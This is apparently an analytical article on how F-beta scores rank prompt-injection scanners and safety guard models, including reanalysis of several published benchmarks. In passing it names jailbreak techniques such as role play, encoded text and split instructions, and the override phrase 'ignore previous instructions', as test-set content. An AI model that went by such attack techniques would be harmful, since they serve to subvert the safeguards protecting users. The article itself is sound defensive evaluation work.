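F-beta combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets the balance. F1 weights precision and recall equally, F2 favours recall, and F0.5 favours precision. Replacing precision and recall with their definitions gives the same score in terms of counts:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

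In the first section's test of 1,000 prompts, the scanner had 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 45 false positives. Its F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 45), or 0.711. Its F2 is 400 / (400 + 80 + 45), or 0.762, which is closer to the scanner's recall of 80%. Its F0.5 is 100 / (100 + 5 + 45), or 0.667, which is closer to the scanner's precision of 64%.

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the lower of the two pulls it down sharply. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a scanner that flags every input has 100% recall and 1% precision. The ordinary average of those is 50.5%, but F1 is about 2%.

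The formula doesn't include true negatives. If a tester adds to the example 9,000 prompts so plainly harmless that the scanner flags none of them, the false-positive rate drops from 5% to 0.45%, but F1 stays at 0.711. F1 still depends on the base rate, because if the extra prompts were like the original benign ones, the scanner would flag 5% of them, and the 450 new false alarms would lower the score.

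The measure comes from document search. C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information retrieval* set out to justify a single measure of how well a search system serves its user, with precision as the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall as the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. Van Rijsbergen began with conditions on how a user might rank pairs of precision and recall. For example, if one system is better than another at the same recall, it should still be better when both have some other recall. He then assumed diminishing returns: a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. The resulting measure of effectiveness is

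E = 1 − 1 / (α / precision + (1 − α) / recall), where α = 1 / (β² + 1)

A lower E is better, and F-beta is 1 − E. The textbook acknowledges that the argument does not lead to a unique measure.

The measure seems to have been named F by accident. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the name to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, whose organisers apparently mistook a different function called F in the textbook for this one.

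### β and β²

F2 gives recall four times the weight of precision in the harmonic mean (0.8 versus 0.2), though people often say it gives recall twice the weight. In general, the ratio of the weights is β², which also multiplies the false negatives in the count formula.

β itself comes from van Rijsbergen's definition of relative importance. He asked at what ratio of precision to recall a user would consider a small gain in one worth an equal loss in the other. Differentiating F-beta shows how the two gains compare:

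effect of a small gain in recall / effect of an equal gain in precision = β² × (precision / recall)²

A small gain in precision and an equal gain in recall raise F-beta by the same amount when recall is β times precision, or twice precision for F2. *Information retrieval* inverts this condition, giving it as precision / recall = β, which would imply that a user who cares more about recall accepts lower recall.

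If precision and recall are both 50%, F2 is 0.500. Raising recall by one percentage point then increases F2 by 0.008, four times the 0.002 increase from raising precision by one point. If precision is 40% and recall is 80%, one more point of either raises F2 by about 0.0055.

### How many false alarms a missed attack is worth

Someone choosing a scanner probably thinks in prompts rather than in points of precision. Call the number of attacks in the test A. Since the true positives and false negatives add up to A, the count formula becomes

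F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / (β²A + TP + FP)

Suppose that the scanner misses one more attack. The numerator falls by 1 + β² and the denominator by 1. To keep the score at F, the scanner must also raise fewer false alarms, say k fewer, so that the denominator falls by 1 + k in total. The score stays the same if the two reductions are themselves in the ratio F:

(1 + β²) / (1 + k) = F, so k = (1 + β² − F) / F

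At a score of F, then, one missed attack counts for as much as k false alarms. The value of k depends on β, which the tester chooses, and on F, which is the result of the test:

| Score | k under F0.5 | k under F1 | k under F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 9 | 24 |

F-beta counts one missed attack as β² false alarms only at a perfect score. F1 counts one missed attack as three false alarms at a score of 0.5 and as nine at 0.2, although it is supposed to treat the two errors alike. F0.5 counts a missed attack as worse than a false alarm at scores below 0.625, although it is supposed to favour precision.

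A low base rate lowers the score, so it changes the exchange rate as well. The example scanner, still with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, gives these results:

| Base rate | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | k under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.711 | 0.762 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.167 | 0.237 | 0.410 | 7.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 64 |

A developer who tunes this scanner for F1 on a balanced benchmark accepts about 1.3 false alarms per extra attack caught. Tuning for F1 on realistic traffic would mean accepting 7 or even 64. There is no obvious reason for an application's tolerance for false alarms to vary in this way.

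### The threshold that maximises F-beta

The same reasoning gives the best threshold for F-beta. Suppose that a scanner's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the prompts with a score of 0.3 really are attacks, and so on for every score. Flagging one more prompt, whose chance of being an attack is q, adds (1 + β²)q to the numerator on average and exactly 1 to the denominator. That raises the score only if (1 + β²)q is greater than the current F. A developer should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the next prompt no longer meets this condition, which happens at

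q = F / (1 + β²)

where F is the highest score that the scanner can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the result for F1, where the best threshold is half the best F1, and noted that their results extend to other values of β. If the best score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.64 for F0.5, 0.40 for F1 and 0.16 for F2. For F1 it can never be above 0.5.

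This threshold restates the exchange rate. Flagging a prompt is worthwhile if k times the chance that it is an attack exceeds the chance that it is benign, and substituting the formula for k gives the same threshold.

Oddly, this means that to maximize F1, a weaker scanner should flag prompts at a lower probability of attack. A scanner whose best F1 is 0.9 should let through a prompt with a 30% chance of being an attack, while one whose best F1 is 0.4 should flag it. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with a threshold that depends only on how harmful each type of error is, not on how well the classifier does on other inputs.

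They also show that, to maximize F1, the right decision about one item depends on the rest of the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive should be flagged if every other item is less likely to be positive. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about two-thirds and the threshold is about one-third, so the same item should not be flagged. That may be acceptable for search results, which a user sees together. But prompts come from different people at different times, and the decision to block one should not depend on the others.

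Few scanners give calibrated scores, and scores calibrated on a benchmark do not stay calibrated when the share of attacks changes. A prompt with a 50% chance of being an attack on a balanced benchmark has only a 1% chance where 1% of prompts are attacks, if everything else is equal. Developers therefore usually search for the best threshold on labelled data instead of calculating it. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that some threshold reaches the highest possible F-beta as long as the scores rank prompts correctly by their probability of being an attack.

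The default threshold may be far from the best one. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several classifiers on 100,000 artificial examples in which positives were rare and the highest possible F1 was 67.5%. Tuning the threshold raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, which two classifiers reached. Logistic regression reached at most 56.5% because its model was too simple for the shape of the data, and changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking of the examples.

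### The score for flagging everything

A program that flags every prompt has a recall of 100%, and its precision is the base rate. Substituting those into the formula gives

F-beta = (1 + β²)p / (β²p + 1)

| Base rate | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.357 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.833 |

Readers should compare every F1 or F2 score with this baseline. On a balanced benchmark, the example scanner's F2 is 0.825, slightly below the 0.833 of a program that blocks every user. Even a scanner with no false alarms would need a recall above 80% to beat the baseline's F2 and above 50% to beat its F1.

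The baseline score from flagging every prompt rises further when most prompts are attacks. On Gakh and Bahsi's dataset, where 11 in 12 prompts are attacks, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.957. At a base rate of 1%, it gives an F2 of 0.048, far below the example scanner's 0.410.

A classifier that can't tell positives from negatives also gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues considered one that gives every item the same score. If it flags c items at random from a batch that contains A positives, its expected F1 is 2cp / (A + c), where p is the share of positives in the batch. This increases with c, however rare the positives are. The same is true of F-beta.

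One example is a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject headings, most of them rare. Such systems often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. If the system loses the features that identify a rare heading, the threshold that maximises macro F1 will make it apply that heading indiscriminately. The average will barely change, because the rare heading's F1 would be close to zero either way. A guardrail with a separate threshold for each category of harm could go wrong in the same way if its developer tuned each threshold for F1. It would block more harmless prompts under the category it detected worst than under any other.

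### How AlignTree used F-beta

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, used F-beta to set the threshold of a jailbreak defence. AlignTree makes the same kind of decision as an input scanner, but it reads the protected model's activations while the model processes a prompt instead of running separately beforehand. One set of features measures how far the activations point in a direction associated with refusal. Another comes from small classifiers trained on activations from individual layers and positions in the prompt. A random forest combines both sets into a harmfulness score by averaging the outputs of 50 shallow decision trees, and the system rejects any prompt that scores above the threshold.

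The researchers wanted to avoid refusing harmless prompts, so they set β to 0.2. For each of nine models, they chose the threshold with the highest F0.2 on a validation set. The threshold for Llama 3.1 8B gave 98.86% accuracy and 98.96% precision on the separate test set, which they take as evidence that it did not overfit.

A β of 0.2 gives precision 25 times the weight of recall in the harmonic mean, not 5 times, because the weighting depends on β². At a score of 0.99, one false alarm lowers the score about as much as 20 missed attacks. With precision held at 99%, a classifier that caught 90% of attacks would have an F0.2 of 0.986, and one that caught only half of them would still have 0.954. F0.2 is a reasonable way to pick a threshold if false alarms are the main worry, but it is a poor measure of how many attacks get through.

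The full system's results fit that preference. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, AlignTree cut the success rate of requests for malicious code from 91% to 4% and refused none of the harmless questions in four test sets. Against a set of "ignore previous instructions" attacks, it cut the success rate only from 50% to 41%. Another defence, in which the model judges its own responses, cut that rate to 16% but refused between 37% and 72% of the harmless questions, depending on the set. The choice of β may explain some of this difference, though the two defences also detect different things.

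Goren and colleagues give two different thresholds for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.88 in the main text and 0.59 in the appendix. If the scores were calibrated and the best F0.2 were about 0.98, the formula would put the threshold at 0.98 / 1.04, or 0.94. An average over decision trees need not be calibrated, so neither threshold has to match this value. The researchers note that harmful prompts are a small share of the traffic in many systems, but they did not adjust for the base rate. In those systems, a threshold that gave 99% precision on their test data would give lower precision.

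### Criticisms of the F-measure

Statisticians have criticised the F-measure for decades, and its omission of true negatives comes up most often. Christen and colleagues give three sets of results on the same 1,000 items, 300 of them positive, which all have an F1 of 0.769. In terms of a scanner, they would look like this:

| | Recall | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 83.3% | 71.4% | 14.3% |
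| Second scanner | 65.0% | 94.2% | 1.7% |
| Third scanner | 93.3% | 65.4% | 21.1% |

The second scanner wrongly blocks 12 of the 700 benign prompts and the third blocks 148. The two would rarely suit the same application, but F1 does not distinguish between them. For this reason, Christen and colleagues advise researchers never to report the F-measure without precision and recall.

Defenders answer that the F-score is meant to leave out true negatives. A search engine correctly ignores billions of irrelevant pages, and *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that an F-score keeps these easy successes from inflating the result. Accuracy counts them, so they can inflate it. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, criticizes the measure but concedes that it is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class.

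That defence works for documents, because a document isn't harmed when a search engine overlooks it. It is weaker for a scanner, whose true negatives are ordinary questions from users who got an answer. Christen and colleagues make the same point about cancer screening, where healthy patients have a strong interest in a correct result. They recommend considering the F-measure only if there is clear evidence that errors in one of the classes are irrelevant to the problem.

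Precision, recall and the base rate together determine the false-positive rate, but F1 alone does not, as the three scanners above show. This weakens a more technical defence of F1, which is that the score does account for true negatives because their number follows from the other counts and the known numbers of attacks and benign prompts. Powers also replies that this calculation breaks down when a system has no true positives and is unreliable when it has very few.

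Powers's more serious charge is that the F-measure rewards guessing. He came across this in software that labels parts of speech. "Water" is a noun roughly 90% of the time, and developers found that they could raise the F-score by making the system always call it a noun, regardless of context. This gives 100% recall and about 90% precision for nouns, so F-beta is at least about 0.90 for any β, even though the system mislabels "water" whenever it is a verb. *Evaluation* (2020) describes the general fault, which is that precision, recall and F-scores don't account for how well a system would do by chance.

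Always giving the same answer earns a high F-score only when the class being scored is common. If the testers had scored verbs instead, a system that always answered "noun" would have had an F-score of zero. Scoring attacks is therefore fairly safe in traffic where attacks are rare, but Powers's objection holds for the many scanner benchmarks in which at least half the inputs are attacks.

He prefers measures such as informedness, which for a scanner is recall minus the false-positive rate. The example scanner has an informedness of 0.75 at any base rate, and flagging everything or nothing gives zero. But informedness gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 benign prompts for each attack, so one missed attack counts as much as 99 false alarms. That weighting would rarely suit an application that blocks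 prompts automatically.

In 2018 Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, raised a different objection. They were studying software that decides whether two database records describe the same person, and they showed that F1 can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = precision / (precision + recall)

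The weight F1 gives to recall depends on the system under test. In the table above, it is 0.46 for the first scanner, 0.59 for the second and 0.41 for the third. Hand and Christen argue that the problem and the user should determine how much recall matters, and that comparing systems by F1 amounts to judging each one by a different standard.

The objection to F1 does not depend on rewriting it as an arithmetic mean, even though the weights in the harmonic mean are always equal. The exchange rate also changes with the score, and it is a count of prompts that stays the same whichever mean is used. Two scanners with the same F1 on the same test have the same exchange rate, so the objection is strongest when their scores are far apart.

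To make the comparison fair, Hand and Christen suggest setting the thresholds so that every system flags the same number of items. This makes the weights equal and F1 unnecessary. When the number of attacks and the number of flagged prompts are both fixed, F1 depends only on the number of attacks caught, so it ranks the scanners in the same order as recall.

The harmonic mean itself has little theory behind it. Christen and colleagues observe that the geometric mean would also satisfy the assumption of diminishing returns, so van Rijsbergen's argument does not single out the harmonic one. Precision and recall are each estimates of a probability, but their mean is not. To give the score a plain meaning, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) proposed F-star, the measure that gives their paper its title:

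F-star = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F-star is the share of prompts that are both attacks and flagged by the scanner, out of all prompts that are either. In the example it is 80 / 145, or 55%. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks scanners in the same order, so it has the same faults as a way of choosing between them.

Averaging F-scores across datasets makes them harder to interpret. Powers objects that an F-score is not a proportion of any real group of items, so there is no sensible way to weight the scores in an average. For a scanner, F1 also changes with the share of attacks in each dataset. The example scanner has an F1 of 0.865 on a balanced test set and 0.237 on one with 1% attacks, although its recall and false-positive rate are the same on both. The average, 0.551, doesn't describe its performance on either set.

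Van Rijsbergen warns in *Information retrieval* that scores from different document collections show which users are better satisfied, not which system is more effective, because one collection may contain a smaller share of relevant documents. He suggests either taking that share into account or using fallout, another name for the false-positive rate. He also notes that his analysis would work just as well with fallout in place of precision.

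## Why the same scanners rank differently under different metrics

One scanner dominates another if it has both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate. The dominant scanner scores better on every metric built from counts of caught attacks and false alarms, including precision, accuracy and F-beta for every β, whatever the base rate.

In most pairs of scanners, one has higher recall and the other has a lower false-positive rate. The size of these differences determines which has the higher precision. Their F-beta ranking also depends on β and the base rate.

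### How F-beta trades one rate for the other

On any one test, F-beta puts scanners in the same order as a simpler expression:

recall / (FPR + L), where L = β² × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the base rate. To get this, write the F-beta count formula in terms of the two rates:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × p × recall / (β²p + p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

If we divide the top and bottom by p × recall, the resulting fraction rises only when recall / (β²p + (1 − p) × FPR) rises. Multiplying this ratio by 1 − p, which is the same for every scanner on the test, gives the expression above.

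Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, show how to compare scanners by F-beta on an ROC chart. If you draw a line to each scanner's operating point from a point at distance L to the left of the bottom left corner, the scanner with the steepest line has the highest F-beta.

When L is zero, the expression is recall / FPR, which ranks scanners in the same order as precision. When L is very large, the false-positive rate barely affects the denominator, so the scanners rank by recall. L falls as the base rate falls, so F1 ranks scanners much as precision does when attacks are rare and much as recall does when they are common.

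The proportion of attacks among the prompts has a large effect. If three-quarters of the prompts are attacks, L for F1 is 3, and raising a scanner's false-positive rate from 5% to 45% increases the denominator by only 13%. A scanner can offset the extra false alarms with 13% more recall, for example 57% instead of 50%. At a base rate of 1%, L is about 0.01 and the same change makes the denominator nearly eight times as large. Better recall can't offset that, because recall can at most double from 50%.

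Ranking scanners by precision gives the same order at every base rate, even though precision falls as injections become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, two fine-tuned classifiers have precision of 0.893 and 0.813 when a tenth of the inputs are injections. At one injection in 1,000 inputs, their precision is 0.070 and 0.038, so the first still ranks higher.

A scanner with higher recall and higher precision than another therefore wins on every F-beta at every base rate, even if its false-positive rate is higher too. If scanner A has the higher recall and scanner B the higher precision, they change places at

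L = (recall of B × FPR of A − recall of A × FPR of B) / (recall of A − recall of B)

A has the higher F-beta when L is above this value, and B when it is below. With many scanners, the ranking changes at many such values. Piérard and colleagues ranked the 16 entries in a medical-imaging contest by F-beta. As they raised β from zero, the order changed from that of precision to that of recall, passing through 44 different rankings. Above a β of about 1.5, the ranking was exactly that of recall.

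### Palit and Woods: a test that is three-quarters attacks

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) found 13 products that filter the inputs and outputs of language models. They could test only seven, mainly because the makers of the closed products did not give them access.

Their benchmark has 500 prompts, of which 379 (75.8%) are malicious and 121 benign. The prompts target four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal-finance chatbot, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. The researchers wrote some of the attacks by hand, using techniques such as role play, encoded text and instructions split into pieces, and generated the rest with three attack tools. They also wrote all but one of the benign ones. Thirty of the benign prompts imitate the form of an attack without harmful intent.

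As a baseline, they also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer "true" for malicious prompts and "false" for benign ones. LangKit, an open-source monitoring library, appears twice because they tested two of its scanners.

The products date from the summer of 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what to buy now. Rebuff, an open-source detector from Protect AI, was last released in January 2024, and its repository has been archived since May 2025, according to AppSec Santa, a website that reviews security tools. LLM Guard is no longer maintained either.

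The table shows results from the test in which the scanners received each prompt without the application's own instructions. Palit and Woods published the first four columns of figures. F0.5 and F2 are calculated from their precision and recall figures, and every figure in the last row is calculated from the base rate.

| Scanner | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | F0.5 (calculated) | F2 (calculated) |
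|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | 93.9% | 43.8% | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.924 |
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | 0.790 | 0.816 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.938 | 0.735 | 0.845 | 0.650 |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 0.944 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.567 |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.964 | 0.659 | 0.814 | 0.554 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.945 | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.415 |
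| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 0.919 | 0.453 | 0.651 | 0.347 |
| LangKit similarity | 21.8% | 9.9% | 0.873 | 0.350 | 0.545 | 0.256 |
| LangKit canary | 13.0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.230 | 0.428 | 0.157 |
| *Flag everything (calculated)* | 100% | 100% | 0.758 | 0.862 | 0.797 | 0.940 |

One scanner dominates the other in only 8 of the 36 pairs. The baseline dominates Rebuff, for example, and Lakera Guard dominates Azure Prompt Shield, Calypso and LangKit's similarity scanner. LLM Guard raises more false alarms than Calypso and so does not dominate it, but it has higher recall and higher precision, which give it a higher F-beta for any beta.

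The two scanners with the highest F1 scores are the baseline, which flags 44% of benign prompts, and Rebuff, which flags 68%. Lakera Guard, which flags 5.7%, ranks fifth. The researchers chose F1 partly because they considered it less biased than accuracy on an unbalanced dataset, but on this dataset F1, accuracy and recall rank all nine scanners in the same order.

F0.5 is supposed to favour precision, and it does move Rebuff from second place to fifth:

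Rebuff's F0.5 = 1.25 × 0.79 × 0.84 / (0.25 × 0.79 + 0.84) = 0.800

LLM Guard, Lakera Guard and Vigil are now ahead of it. But the baseline stays first because L is 0.78 on this benchmark, so even with a β of 0.5, the baseline's extra recall still outweighs its false alarms. Lakera Guard would overtake the baseline only with a β below about 0.35.

The program that flags everything is harder to beat than any of the products:

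F1 = 2 × 0.758 / (0.758 + 1) = 0.862

F2 = 5 × 0.758 / (4 × 0.758 + 1) = 0.940

It has a higher F1 and higher accuracy than every security tool, with an accuracy of 75.8% against 71.4% for Rebuff. It also has a higher F2 than the baseline.

Palit and Woods named Lakera Guard and LLM Guard the best tools overall and judged the baseline and Rebuff unusable because of their false alarms. That verdict seems right, but it does not match their own F1 scores, which played little part in it.

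In a repeat of the test with each application's instructions placed before the prompt, the baseline flagged 85.9% of benign prompts but still had the highest F1, at 0.874. Lakera Guard was second, at 0.809. Rebuff was excluded because it took three to five minutes per prompt.

The order changed on a third test, a public dataset from the company Deepset with 263 attacks and 399 benign prompts. Lakera Guard had the highest F1 (0.823), ahead of the baseline (0.729), because its recall rose to 70.7% and its false-positive rate fell to 0.7%. The lower base rate, about 40%, does not explain the change, since the baseline would still lead at that base rate with the recall and false-positive rates from the first test. Palit and Woods suspect that the attacks were simpler and that some vendors had trained on them.

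F2 gives a different winner even on that dataset. Calculated from the published precision and recall, F2 is 0.848 for the baseline, 0.749 for Lakera Guard, and 0.767 for flagging everything.

### The same scanners when 1% of prompts are attacks

Palit and Woods acknowledge that their mix of prompts is the reverse of real traffic, where the vast majority are benign. Their recall and false-positive rates are enough to recalculate the scores for a different mix, on the assumption that the rates themselves stay the same. At a base rate of 1%, each attack comes with 99 benign prompts, so

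F-beta = (1 + β²) × recall / (β² + recall + 99 × FPR)

For Lakera Guard, F2 is 5 × 0.501 / (4 + 0.501 + 99 × 0.057), or 0.247. The last two columns below come from the same kind of calculation, using results from the first test.

| Scanner | F1 as published (75.8% attacks) | F1 at 1% (calculated) | F2 at 1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | 0.903 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Rebuff | 0.816 | 0.024 | 0.058 |
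| LLM Guard | 0.735 | 0.088 | 0.180 |
| Vigil | 0.667 | 0.099 | 0.192 |
| Lakera Guard | 0.659 | 0.140 | 0.247 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.525 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 0.453 | 0.064 | 0.121 |
| LangKit similarity | 0.350 | 0.040 | 0.078 |
| LangKit canary | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.157 |
| *Flag everything* | 0.862 | 0.020 | 0.048 |

On F1, Rebuff falls from second place to last, and the baseline falls from first to seventh. Lakera Guard leads on F2, but LangKit's canary scanner leads on F1, even though it ranked last on the benchmark and misses 87% of attacks. Its F1 is the same in both columns because it raised no false alarms, so adding benign prompts does not reduce its precision. A single false alarm among the 121 benign prompts would have reduced its F1 at this base rate to 0.134, below Lakera Guard's.

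The formula for the crossing point shows where the lead changes hands. For the baseline and LLM Guard, it gives

L = (0.604 × 0.438 − 0.939 × 0.123) / (0.939 − 0.604) = 0.445

For F1, L is p / (1 − p), so the crossing is at a base rate of 0.445 / 1.445, or 31%. Doing the same for the other leaders gives the base rates at which each scanner comes first, again calculated from the published rates:

| Leading scanner | Under F0.5 | Under F1 | Under F2 |
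|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | above 64% | above 31% | above 10% |
| LLM Guard | 51% to 64% | 21% to 31% | 6% to 10% |
| Lakera Guard | 7% to 51% | 2% to 21% | 0.5% to 6% |
| LangKit canary | below 7% | below 2% | below 0.5% |

Four of the nine scanners can rank first on F1, depending only on the share of prompts that are attacks. A vendor who could choose the mix of prompts could therefore pick the winner without changing any prompt's label or any scanner's threshold. The table also shows that β is a poor guide to the ranking without the base rate. F2 favours recall, yet at a base rate of 5% it ranks Lakera Guard above the baseline, while F0.5 on the benchmark itself ranks the baseline above Lakera Guard.

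### A β halfway between precision and recall

Piérard and colleagues propose a way to choose β from the results. They count the swaps of neighbouring scanners needed to turn the precision ranking into the recall ranking, and pick the β at which half of those swaps have happened as β increases. This β equals the square root of the median β² at which two scanners change places.

This gives a β of about 0.2 for the first Palit and Woods test. In the ranking calculated from the published rates at that value, Lakera Guard is first, LLM Guard second and the baseline fifth. Palit and Woods also preferred the top two tools, but on other grounds.

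The agreement may be a coincidence, since the method uses no information about the harm either error does. The halfway ranking also depends on which scanners are compared. Adding a poor scanner could change β enough to reverse the order of two good ones.

Piérard and colleagues tested the method on 53 videos, each with results from about 60 programs that separate moving objects from the background. The halfway β ranged from 0.29 to 22.79 across the videos, so no fixed β is a neutral choice. On average, precision and recall ranked 62% of program pairs in the same order. For the other pairs, whose order depends on β, F1 agreed with the halfway ranking about 78% of the time. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach to other pairs of metrics.

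### Harsh and colleagues: 14 guard models

Palit and Woods had few prompts and an extreme base rate. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) had neither problem, but which model ranks first still depends on the metric.

The benchmark covers 14 open-source models, tested on 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 (54.7%) are unsafe and 35,938 are safe. The models look for harmful content, such as threats, hate speech and sexual material, and the benchmark does not focus on prompt injection. Three of its four source datasets contain only unsafe texts. The fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, supplies all the safe texts and most of the unsafe ones. The researchers labelled a RealToxicityPrompts text unsafe if its automated toxicity score was above 0.5.

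The paper reports recall, precision and F1 but not the false-positive rate, which can be calculated from its other figures. GPT-OSS Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, has a recall of 24.86%, so it flagged about 10,790 of the unsafe texts. Its precision of 80.68% means that it also flagged about 2,580 of the safe texts, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. Confusion matrices elsewhere in the paper imply a rate of about 21%, but this is probably a mistake, because the accuracy and AUC in the main results also give about 7%.

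In the table below, recall, precision and the first F1 column are the published figures, and the other three columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | FPR (calculated) | F2 (calculated) | F1 at 1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 0.688 | 0.756 | 46.0% | 0.804 | 0.035 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 0.749 | 0.761 | 31.2% | 0.768 | 0.047 |
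| WildGuard | 73.8% | 0.729 | 0.734 | 33.2% | 0.736 | 0.043 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 0.732 | 0.720 | 31.4% | 0.713 | 0.043 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 0.768 | 0.726 | 25.1% | 0.703 | 0.052 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 0.772 | 0.715 | 23.8% | 0.685 | 0.053 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 0.761 | 0.693 | 24.1% | 0.658 | 0.050 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 0.671 | 0.635 | 35.8% | 0.616 | 0.033 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 0.569 | 0.578 | 53.7% | 0.584 | 0.021 |
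| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 0.740 | 0.604 | 21.7% | 0.545 | 0.044 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 0.822 | 0.586 | 11.9% | 0.500 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 0.785 | 0.468 | 11.0% | 0.377 | 0.054 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 0.807 | 0.380 | 7.2% | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 0.654 | 0.254 | 10.1% | 0.186 | 0.028 |

Qwen Guard has the highest recall, Nemotron Safety the highest F1, ShieldGemma the highest precision and GPT-OSS Safeguard the lowest false-positive rate. Harsh and colleagues consider missed harmful content worse than false alarms, so they rank by recall and recommend Qwen Guard, although it flags nearly half of the safe texts.

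The finding that larger models are no better is also based on recall. The largest model ranks first on false-positive rate, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard ranks third.

Nemotron Safety has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than WildGuard, MD-Judge, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard. DynaGuard likewise beats DuoGuard on both rates, and GPT-OSS Safeguard beats MetaHateBERT on both. On these results, someone choosing a single model has no reason to pick any of those six over the model that beats it, whatever the application. Nemotron Safety's false-positive rate is only 0.2 points lower than MD-Judge's, but its recall is 6 points higher.

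GPT-OSS Safeguard's lower false-positive rate is less impressive than it looks, because ShieldGemma has higher recall and precision. If a developer ignored 40% of ShieldGemma's flags at random, its false-positive rate would fall to about 7.2% and its recall to about 27.5%, still above GPT-OSS Safeguard's 24.9%.

Flagging everything has a higher F2 than all 14 models:

F2 = 5 × 43,393 / (4 × 43,393 + 79,331) = 0.858

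The best model, Qwen Guard, reaches 0.804. On F1, flagging everything scores 0.707, higher than 8 of the 14 models. F2 also ranks the models in exactly the same order as recall, so a developer who chose it to give precision some weight would get a ranking in which precision made no difference.

At a base rate of 1%, F1 instead ranks all 14 models in the same order as precision. ShieldGemma moves up from tenth to first, and Qwen Guard drops from second to eleventh.

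Nemotron Safety has a higher F1 than Qwen Guard, but a small change would reverse their order. The order reverses at an L of about 1.39, and the benchmark's L for F1 is 1.21. Qwen Guard would have scored higher if unsafe texts had made up 60% of the benchmark instead of 54.7%, or if β had been 1.1 instead of 1.

The paper contains a test of this kind, though for another purpose. Harsh and colleagues relabelled RealToxicityPrompts with stricter and looser toxicity cutoffs, which changed the share of unsafe texts, and recalculated every model's scores:

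| Toxicity cutoff | Share unsafe | Highest F1 | Qwen Guard's F1 | Qwen Guard's rank on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | Qwen Guard, 0.819 | 0.819 | 1st |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | Qwen Guard, 0.822 | 0.822 | 1st |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | Nemotron Safety, 0.761 | 0.756 | 2nd |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | DynaGuard, 0.618 | 0.582 | 7th |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | Granite Guardian, 0.553 | 0.494 | 10th |

They conclude that the rankings are stable across cutoffs. Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cutoff, but its F1 rank falls from first to tenth. Moving the cutoff changes recall and the false-positive rate as well as the base rate, so the change in base rate may not explain the whole drop.

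### Scanners at the same false-positive rate

Much of the difference between rankings in both studies arises because each scanner ran at its own operating point. If two scanners have the same false-positive rate, recall / (FPR + L) depends only on recall. Precision, accuracy and every F-beta then rank the two scanners in the same order as recall does, at any base rate.

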